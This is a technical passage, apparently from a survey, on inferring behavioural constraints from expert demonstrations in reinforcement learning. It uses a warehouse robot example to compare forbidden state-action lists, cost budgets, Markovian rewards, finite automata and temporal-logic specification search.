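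We can write the robot's trajectories as strings of places, such as AMC. Each action leads to a different place, so forbidding a state-action pair means forbidding two adjacent letters, and a list of such pairs defines a strictly 2-local set ($k=2$). Rule 1 permits AMC and BMD. Because both strings contain M, any strictly 2-local set that contains them must also contain AMD, which joins the start of the first to the end of the second. With $k=3$, the strings would have to share two consecutive letters for this swap to work, so a set can contain AMC and BMD without containing AMD.

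However long the window is, a longer one can check more rules. *On the Generative Capacity of Contextual Grammars* (2022) illustrates this with strings that repeat an *a* followed by exactly $h$ *b*s any number of times. A window of $h+1$ letters can check this pattern, but a window of $h$ letters can't. Similarly, if a robot must recharge after exactly three deliveries, a three-step window can't distinguish the third delivery from a fourth, because it contains three deliveries in both cases.

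The list also grows quickly as the runs get longer. A 9×9 grid with eight moves has at most 648 state-action pairs, but up to 2.7 million runs of five pairs. If the robot can wait at M, no fixed length is enough. Forbidding the right runs of up to ten places rules out going from A to D with up to eight steps at M, but a robot that earns more at D could learn to wait at M for nine.

Patterns with gaps avoid this problem. *Extracting Subregular constraints from Regular stringsets* (Rogers and Lambert, 2019) starts from an automaton that checks a rule and computes the smallest set of forbidden runs that approximates the rule as tightly as possible. It does the same for *piecewise* factors, in which the letters must occur in order but need not be adjacent. "A, and later D" is then a single entry, however long the robot waits in between, and Rule 2 needs two entries. Gapped patterns still can't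 express the shaded-area rule. Any route can be the last part of a permitted trajectory that began with a long stay in the shade, so forbidding any gapped pattern in the route would also forbid a permitted trajectory.

### Additive budgets

A learner could instead give each step a cost and limit the total for the trajectory. For Rule 1, it would set a cost of 1 at both A and D, and a limit of 1. The total is then 0 for BC, 1 for AC and BD, and 2 for AD, so only AD exceeds the limit.

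The shaded-area rule is also a budget if costs can be negative. If each unshaded state has a cost of 1, each shaded state has a cost of −1, and the limit is 0, the total is within the limit exactly when at least half of the states in the trajectory are shaded. So the example that introduced multi-state combinatorial constraints needs only a running total. The negative costs are essential if trajectories can be of any length, because a permitted trajectory can visit any cell any number of times if it spends enough time in the shade. With non-negative costs, every cell would need a cost of 0, and the budget would not forbid any trajectory. The survey by Liu and colleagues allows only non-negative costs in its definition of constrained reinforcement learning.

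A single budget cannot express Rule 2 even with negative costs. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the total costs of the steps through each place, and let $L$ be the limit, after subtracting the costs of any steps that all four trajectories share. The rule requires

$$a + c \le L, \qquad b + d \le L, \qquad a + d > L, \qquad b + c > L.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a+b+c+d \le 2L$, but adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d > 2L$, which is a contradiction. Discounting doesn't change this, because each choice comes at a fixed time and the four numbers can include the discount.

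The warehouse has 16 possible sets of permitted trajectories, counting the set that permits nothing. The table shows how many each method can express.

| Trajectories permitted | Possible sets | Forbidden pairs | One budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **10** | **14** |

A list of forbidden pairs leaves some options open at each of the two choices and permits every combination of them. Each choice has three non-empty selections of options, so a list can produce nine sets of permitted trajectories, plus the empty set. A budget can produce all of these and can also exclude any single trajectory, as in Rule 1, which adds four more sets. The only two sets it cannot produce are the one Rule 2 permits and its mirror image, which contains only AD and BC.

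The share of trajectory sets that a list of forbidden pairs can express falls quickly as choices are added. Four two-way choices in a row give 16 trajectories and 65,536 possible sets of trajectories. Lists can express 82 of these sets. A single budget can express 1,882, the number of linear threshold functions of four yes-or-no variables.

Several budgets together can express rules that a single budget cannot. Two budgets, each with a limit of 1, can express Rule 2. One puts costs on A and D, which excludes AD, and the other puts costs on B and C, which excludes BC. In the warehouse, a separate budget for each forbidden trajectory is always enough, but the number of budgets may grow as fast as the number of trajectories.

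Some rules about order cannot be expressed by any number of budgets. Suppose A and D are side rooms off M, and the robot visits both, returning to M each time. Visiting A before D is dangerous, as before, but visiting D first is safe. The two trajectories contain the same state-action pairs the same number of times, so without discounting, every sum of step costs is the same for both.

### Equal visit frequencies

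Most methods do not apply a budget to each trajectory. They limit the average cost over many runs, which is a weaker requirement. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the average number of times per run that an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Average cost and average reward depend on the agent's behaviour only through these visit frequencies, also called the *occupancy measure*.

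An expert who always obeys Rule 2 and takes AC and BD equally often passes each of A, B, C and D in half of its runs. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the dock and again at M does too, and it takes each state-action pair as often as the expert does. But the coin-tosser takes AD or BC in half of its runs, while the expert never does.

No per-step reward or average per-step cost distinguishes the two agents. The two budgets that captured Rule 2 for individual trajectories fail when applied to averages, because both agents average a cost of exactly 1 on each budget, so the coin-tosser meets both limits. A learner that compares average step costs would accept the coin-tosser as a perfect imitation of the expert.

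This is an instance of a general result. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy, including one that uses the whole history, some memoryless policy has the same visit frequencies. (The proof needs a mild condition that always holds when there is discounting.) With finitely many states and actions, the memoryless policy is

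$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the average number of visits to the state. The expert visits M once per run and turns towards C in half of its runs, so the formula gives a probability of 1/2 for C. Applied to the expert, it produces the coin-tosser.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has one state and two actions, looping back or ending the run. The agent always loops three times and then stops. Without discounting, its memoryless counterpart loops with probability 3/4 at each step. It also averages three loops per run, but it makes exactly three in only about 11% of runs. They also prove that the memoryless policy can produce every trajectory the original policy can. Imitating an expert's visit frequencies therefore never rules out the expert's own trajectories, but it can add forbidden ones.

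A cost on whole trajectories can distinguish the expert from the coin-tosser. If AD and BC each have a cost of 1 and the other two trajectories have a cost of 0, the expert's average cost is 0 and the coin-tosser's is 1/2. Liu and colleagues note that trajectory costs can be more expressive than sums of costs over individual steps, and suggest that a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, could predict them.

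### What per-step rewards can express

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current step, cannot capture some tasks, such as "do this before that". In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some environments and some sets of policies, no Markovian reward makes the policies in the set better than all others.

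One of their examples has the same structure as Rule 2. An agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and should choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. In another example, three of the four policies are acceptable, as in Rule 1. Any reward that makes those three equally good makes the fourth equally good too, so a suitable reward exists only if some of the three are allowed to be better than others.

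This matters for the maximum entropy model, in which probabilities depend on the exact rewards. Under any reward that is a sum over steps,

$$P(AC)\,P(BD) = P(AD)\,P(BC),$$

because both products contain the same step rewards. If AC, BC and BD are equally likely, AD must be equally likely as well, so no such reward can produce the probabilities of 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 1/3 that Rule 1 requires. Suppose we turn the budget for Rule 1 into a penalty of 3 at A and at D. The robot then takes AD in only 0.2% of runs, but it takes BC in 91%, because the penalties also discourage AC and BD.

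Such failures also occur in randomly generated examples. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one increased as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. To test a set, they computed the visit frequencies of its policies and of policies that differ from them by one action, then used a linear program to look for a reward that separates the two groups. The program cannot find one for Rule 2, because the two permitted trajectories have the same average visit frequencies as the two forbidden ones.

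Whether a Markovian reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markovian reward can always make a given policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. For instance, a reward can make AC the robot's best trajectory. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. Under this test, no Markovian reward can express the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

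Skalse and Abate also describe tasks that concern what an agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". If a robot never turns back, its trajectory alone does not show whether it obeyed this rule, because that also depends on whether the robot could have returned in that environment.

Bowling and others (2023) proved an exact condition for preferences in general. According to the summary in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a Markovian reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two possible futures only rescales the difference between them. Rule 2 violates this axiom because the robot should prefer C to D after A, but D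 to C after B.

Abel and Ho also explain that Markovian rewards remain attractive because they suit dynamic programming and so fit many existing algorithms. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Temporal logic and reward machines (rewards with a finite memory) can each express tasks that the other cannot.

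All these limits depend on how the robot's state is defined. If the state at M included whether the robot had come via A or B, turning towards D after A would be a separate state-action pair, and forbidding that pair would be enough to enforce Rule 1.

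## Adding memory to the state, and what it costs

Adding memory to the state works for any rule about the past. In the extreme case, the state at each step is the whole trajectory so far. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) calls this *unrolling* the model. Every complete trajectory then ends with a unique state-action pair, so a list of forbidden pairs can exclude any set of trajectories. But the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. With eight moves per step and 50 steps, there are up to $8^{50}$ trajectories, or about $1.4 \times 10^{45}$.

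Most rules need much less. Rule 1 depends on one fact about the past, which is whether the robot has been at A.

### A finite automaton for Rule 1

A *finite automaton* stores such facts. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, define a deterministic one in the standard way, as a tuple $(Q, q_I, \Sigma, \delta, F)$. $Q$ is a finite set of memory values, $q_I$ is the starting value, and $\Sigma$ is the set of labels the automaton can read, which in the warehouse are the places. The update rule $\delta$ gives exactly one next value for each pair of current value and label. The automaton accepts a run if the last memory value is in $F$.

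For Rule 1, three values are enough. The automaton starts at "clear", and the table gives its updates.

| Current value | Robot reaches A | Robot reaches D | Robot reaches another place |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | after A | clear | clear |
| after A | after A | broken | after A |
| broken | broken | broken | broken |

It accepts "clear" and "after A".

The *product model* adds the memory value to the robot's state, so each state is a pair $(s,q)$. The actions and rewards stay the same. When the robot moves to $s'$, the memory value becomes $q' = \delta(q, s')$.

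The robot starts at (dock, clear). Going to A takes it to (A, after A), and going to B takes it to (B, clear). From there it reaches the junction M as either (M, after A) or (M, clear), so the junction is now two states. Turning towards D leads to (D, broken) from (M, after A) and to (D, clear) from (M, clear). Six places and three memory values make 18 combinations, of which the robot can reach nine.

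Rule 1 now forbids one state-action pair, turning towards D at (M, after A). Rule 2 forbids another, turning towards C at (M, clear), because a robot that reaches M without passing A must have passed B. If a third route led to M, Rule 2 would need a separate memory value for B.

Some rules, such as the shaded-area rule, can only be checked at the end of a trajectory, so for these the list forbids stopping with a memory value outside $F$. Scobee and Sastry's procedure for dead ends then removes any earlier action after which the robot could no longer finish properly. Any rule that a finite automaton can check therefore becomes a list of forbidden pairs in the product model.

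### Running the two passes on the product

The product is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the method of Ziebart and colleagues works on it without changes. For deterministic moves, the backward pass starts with $Z = 1$ at the end of the run and computes

$$Z_t(s,q) = \sum_{a\ \text{permitted in}\ (s,q)} e^{r(s,a)}\, Z_{t+1}(s',q').$$

The probability of each action is its term's share of this sum. The forward pass then starts at the dock and uses these probabilities to compute how often the robot reaches each product state. With rewards set to zero, the results are as follows.

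| Product state | $Z$, Rule 1 | Probability, Rule 1 | $Z$, Rule 2 | Probability, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dock | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| M, having passed A | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| M, having passed B | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The values at the dock match the $3e^R$ and $2e^R$ found earlier by listing the trajectories. Under Rule 1, the robot has two ways to finish after B but only one after A, so it goes to B twice as often.

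The robot must also keep its memory after training, because under Rule 1 a memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies would take AD in $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$ of its runs.

Each pass handles every action in every product state at every time step, so a run of $T$ steps takes about $T\,|S|\,|A|\,|Q|$ updates, which is proportional to the number of memory values, $|Q|$. On a 9×9 grid with eight moves and 50 steps, a pass takes 32,400 updates without memory and 64,800 with two memory values. A learner repeats the passes each time it adjusts the reward or tries another constraint.

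### How much memory different rules need

The table compares some rules, leaving out the value for "broken".

| Rule | Memory values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter D | 1 | 1 |
| Never enter D after A | 2 | 2 |
| Visit $k$ sites in a fixed order | $k+1$ | 31 for $k=30$ |
| At least half the states shaded, over $T$ steps | at most $2T+1$ | 101 for $T=50$ |
| $m$ separate rules of the form "after this, never that" | $2^m$ | 1,024 for $m=10$ |
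| Visit $k$ sites in any order | $2^k$ | 1,073,741,824 for $k=30$ |

For the shaded-area rule, the memory is a counter holding the running total from the additive budget. Over $T$ steps it stays between $-T$ and $T$. On the 9×9 grid with 50 steps, this raises the number of updates per pass to about 3.3 million, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. But if runs can be of any length, no finite automaton can check the rule. A robot that has spent $n$ steps outside the shade needs at least $n$ steps in it, so the memory must distinguish every possible $n$.

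Visiting 30 sites in any order would take about 35 trillion updates per pass on the same grid. No automaton for this task can use fewer than $2^k$ values, because each set of visited sites needs its own. Suppose two sets, $X$ and $Y$, led to the same value, and $X$ contained a site that $Y$ didn't. A robot that has visited $X$ can finish by visiting only the sites outside $X$, so the automaton must accept. It would then also accept a robot that has visited $Y$ and continues in the same way, although that robot never visits that site.

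In *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński prove this bound for infinite runs, and also the $k+1$ bound for a fixed order. They also show that a robot that patrols forever and must keep returning to all $k$ sites needs only $k+1$ values. The automaton can wait for the sites in a fixed order and ignore visits out of turn, because the robot will return to every site.

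Memory requirements multiply when rules are combined. Tracking one sequence of three events takes 4 values, so tracking two independent sequences takes $4 \times 4 = 16$. Software may use more than this minimum, and Cichoń and colleagues got 25 values for such a pair with the translation program LTL2BA and 31 with SPOT.

### Translating temporal logic

These programs start from a formula in *temporal logic*, which is usually easier to write than an automaton. De Giacomo and Vardi define the main operators for finite runs in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. "Always $\varphi$", written $\Box\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now to the end. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond\varphi$, means that it holds now or at some later step. "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" means that $\psi$ holds now or later and $\varphi$ holds at every step before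 then. Rule 1 is

$$\Box(A \rightarrow \neg\Diamond D),$$

or "always, if the robot is at A, it is not eventually at D".

A finite automaton can check any formula in this logic, and it can also check some properties that no formula in the logic can express. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a run having an even number of steps, which an automaton needs two values to check.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues recall in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) that translating a formula about finite runs into a deterministic automaton can require a number of memory values doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential) in the formula's length. The worst case is the same for formulas about infinite runs, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) confirms that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

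Suppose each parcel in the warehouse has a label with $k$ marks that are either present or absent. The robot scans some parcels and then delivers one, whose label must match one that it scanned. A formula of length proportional to $k$ can state this rule by requiring that, at some scan, each mark is present if and only if it is present at the last step. But a deterministic automaton must remember the set of labels scanned so far. There are $2^k$ possible labels and therefore $2^{2^k}$ possible sets, or about 4.3 billion with five marks.

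A *nondeterministic* automaton, which may have several possible next values, needs far fewer. It accepts a run if at least one sequence of updates ends in an accepting value. In the parcel example, it can guess during one scan that the current label will be the one that matches, and store only that label. This takes about $2^k$ values, or slightly more than 32 for five marks. Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, note that deterministic automata grow doubly exponentially in these translations, but nondeterministic ones grow only exponentially.

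A learner that needs $Z$ cannot simply use the smaller automaton. If the robot scans two parcels with the matching label, either guess leads to acceptance. The product then contains the same trajectory twice, so the backward pass counts it twice. A deterministic automaton avoids this error because it has only one sequence of updates for each trajectory.

Another option is a logic whose operators refer only to the past. Aminof and colleagues report that even a deterministic automaton for such a formula needs a number of values at most exponential in the formula's length. Rule 1 is just as short in this form: "always so far, if the robot was at D, it had not been at A". But the parcel rule's automaton needs $2^{2^k}$ values, so the length of a past-only formula for it must grow at least in proportion to $2^k$.

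### Finding one trajectory and counting them all

For some rules, the problem itself is hard, whatever representation is used. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

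A *simple path* is a route that never visits the same place twice. It is easy to check whether a proposed route is simple and visits every place, but much harder to find such a route or show that none exists. *The All-Paths and Cycles Graph Kernel* (2017) cites this as a known NP-complete problem, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. If a robot must visit every cell exactly once, just deciding whether any trajectory is permitted can be intractable.

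The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A *#P-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. It is also at least as hard as every problem in NP, because if you know how many solutions there are, you know whether there are any.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. To find a simple path between two points, a robot can take any route and cut out the loops. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems*, proved that counting the simple paths between two points is #P-complete. According to *Effectively Counting s-t Simple Paths in Directed Graphs* (2021), this holds whether or not the connections are one-way. A 9×9 grid with moves in four directions has about 3.3 quadrillion simple paths between opposite corners.

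The rule "never enter the same cell twice" is therefore easy to state but hard to learn with. The automaton has to track which cells the robot has visited, and 81 cells have $2^{81}$ subsets (about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$). If the robot may revisit cells, the backward pass can count all the routes of a given length without any extra memory.

To act well, a robot needs only one good permitted trajectory, which it can find in the product model by replacing the sum in the backward pass with a maximum. A maximum entropy learner must compute $Z$, which sums over all permitted trajectories. With rewards set to zero, $Z$ is the number of permitted trajectories, so computing it for "never enter the same cell twice" means counting simple paths.

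The total $Z$ matters for inferring both rewards and constraints. Ziebart and colleagues improve a reward by comparing the average features of the demonstrations with the model's predictions, which depend on $Z$. Scobee and Sastry use $Z$ to rank candidate constraints. We cannot tell from a few permitted trajectories how many others share the probability.

Ding and Xue use a randomised approximation called XOR-sampling because, they say, forward-backward dynamic programming can hardly handle hard combinatorial constraints. This is a good reason to approximate for rules such as "never enter the same cell twice", but a weaker one for their shaded-area example, where a counter with at most $2T+1$ values makes the exact computation fast.

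### Choosing the memory before knowing the rule

Product models are common in reinforcement learning when someone supplies the rule. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) use SPOT to translate a temporal-logic formula into an automaton. They then find the memory values from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting value, and the updates that lead to them. Negating the conditions for those updates gives a separate safety condition for each memory value. For Rule 1, "clear" would have no restriction, and "after A" would have the condition "not at D".

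The agent then learns to predict the lowest safety score it will get during the rest of the run, where a negative score means a violation. Manganaris and colleagues find this easier to learn than a sum of future costs, because the agent only needs to know whether it will break the rule at least once. However, their formal requirement applies to the average of this lowest score over runs, so when outcomes are random, a policy can meet the requirement and still break the rule in some runs. They tested the method in several simulated tasks and on a robot arm reaching into a cluttered, cabinet-like space.

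In constraint inference, the formula isn't given. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that in inverse reinforcement learning, a designer who doesn't know what the agent is pursuing can't know which history to record. Suppose an engineer guesses that battery charging matters and adds a memory value for whether the warehouse robot has charged. M still splits into two copies, but robots from A and robots from B can reach both. If charging is unrelated to the route, the forbidden-pair list can express Rule 1 no better than before.

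Recording more of the history is safer but adds states. A yes-or-no flag for each of $n$ places multiplies the number of states by up to $2^n$, and the flags still don't record the order in which the robot visited the places. Recording everything brings back the full unrolling. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia reduce its size with binary decision diagrams, which merge histories whose differences don't affect whether the run will satisfy the rule. But this merging requires a candidate rule to test.

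An agent can also learn the automaton from experience if the environment provides the right evidence. In a simulation by Corazza and colleagues, an agent moves around a 5×5 grid with four gene sites and treats a patient whose symptoms keep getting worse. The symptoms start to improve if the agent visits sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order. The agent needs five memory values to track this sequence. A standard learning algorithm without memory failed to trigger the improvement in 58% of its evaluation runs.

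Corazza and colleagues' method starts with an automaton that has a single value. Whenever a run contradicts the current automaton, a logic solver finds the smallest one consistent with all the contradictory runs so far. The method recovered the correct automaton and performed as well as an agent that knew the sequence from the start. It relies on what they call *markers*, events that can happen only before the change or only after it. For example, symptoms can worsen only before the change, so if they worsen, the sequence is not yet complete.

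Expert demonstrations don't mark forbidden behaviour, because every run is an example of what the rule permits. The smallest automaton consistent with permitted runs alone has one memory value and accepts every trajectory.

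## 2017 to 2021: inferring rules about whole trajectories

Between 2017 and 2021, while work on constraint inference was still producing lists of forbidden state-action pairs, several research groups inferred yes-or-no rules about whole trajectories. A rule that allows every trajectory is consistent with any set of expert runs, but a stricter rule may explain them better. To find stricter rules, the groups compared how often the expert breaks a rule with how often, for example, random actions would break it. If random actions would break a rule half the time and the expert never does, the expert is probably trying to follow it.

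### Comparing the expert with random actions

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a *specification* as a set of trajectories of a fixed length. A trajectory satisfies the specification if it is in the set, so Rule 2 is the set containing AC and BD. The paper treats the specification as a reward of 1 for trajectories that satisfy it and 0 for all others, and applies the maximum entropy model to this reward.

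Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy a rule, and $\bar p$ the share of demonstrations that satisfy it. The model starts from each trajectory's probability under random actions. It multiplies this by $\bar p/\tilde p$ if the trajectory satisfies the rule and by $(1-\bar p)/(1-\tilde p)$ if not. The average gain in log-likelihood per demonstration, compared with random actions, is then

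$$\bar p \ln\frac{\bar p}{\tilde p} + (1-\bar p)\ln\frac{1-\bar p}{1-\tilde p}.$$

If the warehouse robot acts at random, it follows each of its four trajectories a quarter of the time, so it satisfies Rule 1 with probability 3/4 and Rule 2 with probability 1/2. If every demonstration obeys both rules, the gain per demonstration is $\ln(4/3) = 0.29$ for Rule 1 and $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for Rule 2. The stricter Rule 2 has the higher gain because random actions satisfy it less often. If the expert instead takes AC, BC and BD equally often, only two thirds of the runs satisfy Rule 2, and its gain falls to 0.06, while Rule 1's gain stays at 0.29.

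Occasional violations reduce a rule's gain only slightly. If one run in 100 is AD, the gain for Rule 1 falls from 0.29 to 0.24, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method a single violation reduces the likelihood of a constraint to zero.

However, the formula gives a rule and its opposite the same gain. If an expert never takes AD, for example, Rule 1 and its opposite, "always take AD", both have a gain of 0.29. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any rule that the expert satisfies less often than random actions would.

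The score also favours overly narrow rules. If the robot has shown only AC, the rule "always take AC" gains $\ln 4 = 1.39$, more than either real rule. Scobee and Sastry also had to avoid this trivial solution, and both methods do so by limiting the pool of candidates.

### Searching a pool of candidates

Finding $\tilde p$ is a counting problem that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note is #P-complete in general, so their search computes it for as few candidates as possible. If two rules accept the same demonstrations and one permits only a subset of the other's trajectories, the stricter rule always scores at least as well. For demonstrations of AC and BD, the search can therefore choose Rule 2 over Rule 1 without computing $\tilde p$ for Rule 1. The algorithm works from the strictest candidates to the loosest, and evaluates a rule only if it accepts more demonstrations than each of the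 rules one step stricter.

They tested the search on a robot in a grid of coloured tiles. The robot already knew that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations to teach it not to recharge while wet, so after stepping in water it had to visit a drying tile before charging. A small grammar over the four tile colours generated 930 candidate rules. The search computed $\tilde p$ for 172 of them, took about 95 seconds, and found the correct rule.

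They also used maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward for the simpler task of recharging while avoiding lava. An agent that maximised this reward behaved correctly on the original grid, but when one charging tile was removed, its highest-reward route went through lava. Requiring both the learned rule and the known one still ruled out lava. This was a single example, and the pool of candidate rules included the correct one.

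### Bad luck and binary decision diagrams

In this model, a rule's likelihood depends only on whether each demonstration satisfied it, so an expert's failed attempt counts as evidence against the true rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe an agent that keeps heading for a yellow tile and away from red ones, but slips and never reaches the yellow tile. Given only this run, the 2017 model ranked the true task below both of its parts and below having no task at all. Their 2019 version uses maximum causal entropy, which evaluates each action by what the agent could know at the time. The 2019 version rated the true task more than three times as likely as any of these alternatives.

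The causal version gives a reward of $\theta$ at the end of a run that satisfies the rule, then works backwards to find $\log Z$, the value of each earlier state. A binary search finds the $\theta$ at which the model satisfies the rule as often as the expert does.

The rule may depend on any part of the history, so this calculation runs over the unrolled model, a tree of all possible histories, which grows exponentially with the length of the run.

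A *binary decision diagram* (BDD) is a compressed version of such a tree, in which every choice is yes-or-no. The compression deletes any choice whose two options lead to identical subtrees and merges identical subtrees wherever they occur. For the warehouse, the full tree has three choices (at the dock, at M after A, and at M after B) and four endings. Under Rule 1, the choice at M after B makes no difference, so it is deleted. That leaves two choices and two endings, "satisfied" and "broken". If the robot also had to make 30 irrelevant two-way choices, the tree would have about 4.3 billion endings, but the diagram would still have the same four nodes.

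The deleted choices still affect the probabilities, so the calculation adds $\ln 2$ to the value for each two-way choice it skips. The value at M after B is therefore $\theta + \ln 2$, the value at M after A is $\ln(e^\theta + 1)$, and the value at the dock is $\ln(3e^\theta + 1)$. With $e^\theta = 3$, the robot obeys Rule 1 in 90% of its runs.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that for runs of $T$ steps, the diagram has at most

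$$T\,(\log_2|A| + q)\cdot 2^q\,|A|\,|S|\,|Q|$$

nodes, where $|Q|$ is the number of memory values that an automaton needs to check the rule. The time to build and use the diagram is polynomial in the same quantities, which is how they turn an exponential algorithm into a polynomial one.

The result holds only for runs of bounded length. The factor $2^q$ appears because $q$ fair coin flips must reproduce, or closely approximate, the randomness of each step. A 1-in-32 chance of slipping takes five flips, and finer probabilities take more. The bound also grows with $|Q|$, which is exponential in the number of sites for rules such as "visit these sites in any order".

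Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that the same calculation is also polynomial on the product model, with the time step added, if the automaton is known. The advantage of a BDD is that it finds the relevant memory automatically and often compresses further.

The experiment used an 8×8 grid on which the agent slipped left with probability 1/32. The task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and not recharge while wet. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded, and the learner received no label identifying the one that failed. For each rule, the table shows the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under that rule minus their log-likelihood under random actions.

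| Rule | Log-likelihood gain | Nodes in diagram |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 | 523 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| All three | 27 | 577 |

The true task clearly scored highest, even though two of its three parts scored worse than random actions on their own. Each diagram took two seconds or less to build. An explicit product with the time step would need 2,560 entries for each memory value. But the eight candidates were written by hand, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to choose which rules to test.

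### Searching automata without a fixed pool

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address that question. Their method, DISS, searches all finite automata over a given set of labels, of which there are infinitely many. It looks for an automaton that minimises

$$\text{size} + w \times \text{surprise},$$

where the surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations and $w$ is a weight. The size term penalises complicated rules.

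DISS generates the negative examples that the expert never provides. It starts with a candidate automaton and predicts how an agent pursuing that rule would behave. It then looks for a step where the demonstrations depart from the prediction, picks a trajectory that branches off there, and reverses the label the candidate gives it. For example, if the expert passed up an option that looked good under the candidate rule, a trajectory using that option becomes a negative example. A logic solver lists small automata that agree with the labels so far, one of them becomes the next candidate, and the cycle repeats. The search sometimes accepts candidates that score worse, and it occasionally resets to the best ones found.

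Suppose the demonstrations are AC, BC and BD, and the first candidate accepts everything. It predicts that a robot at M will turn towards D half the time, but the robot that came through A turned towards C. AD is the only trajectory that branches off from the demonstrations, so DISS labels it as a violation. Once later rounds have labelled the three demonstrations as acceptable, the smallest automata that fit have two memory values. One of them requires the robot to pass B or C, which is equivalent to Rule 1 in this warehouse. If someone added a third exit, E, this automaton would wrongly forbid going from A to E.

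The experiments reused the wet robot example, now with a 1/32 chance that wind would push the robot down. In one experiment, DISS received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four tile colours. In the other, it received one unfinished demonstration, along with the rules that the robot had to recharge and avoid lava. In both, DISS learned that the robot must dry off between touching water and recharging. When it had the two rules in advance, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds.

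DISS found better-scoring automata than a method that listed automata in order of size and a version that chose the branching points at random. Running times differed less. With two demonstrations, DISS took 542 seconds, the listing method 617 and the random version 764. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues simplified the problem by removing blank tiles and collapsing repeated colours, which favours rules that don't involve counting.

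The learned automata differed from the true one on some sequences that were hard to tell apart on this map within the 15-step limit. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. For example, if a task forbids lava but the map has none, no search method can discover the ban.

### Fitting temporal logic formulas

Other groups searched for formulas in temporal logic. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) also compares the expert with random behaviour, but it measures how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. Its *violation cost* is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Without this discount, AD has a violation cost of 1 under Rule 1, because deleting the visit to either A or D is enough. Random actions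 therefore average a violation cost of 1/4, and an obedient expert has a violation cost of 0.

They used a genetic algorithm to look for formulas that were short and distinguished the expert's behaviour from random behaviour. In principle the method can handle any formula, but in the experiments they considered only those that begin with "always". The method also requires the transition probabilities.

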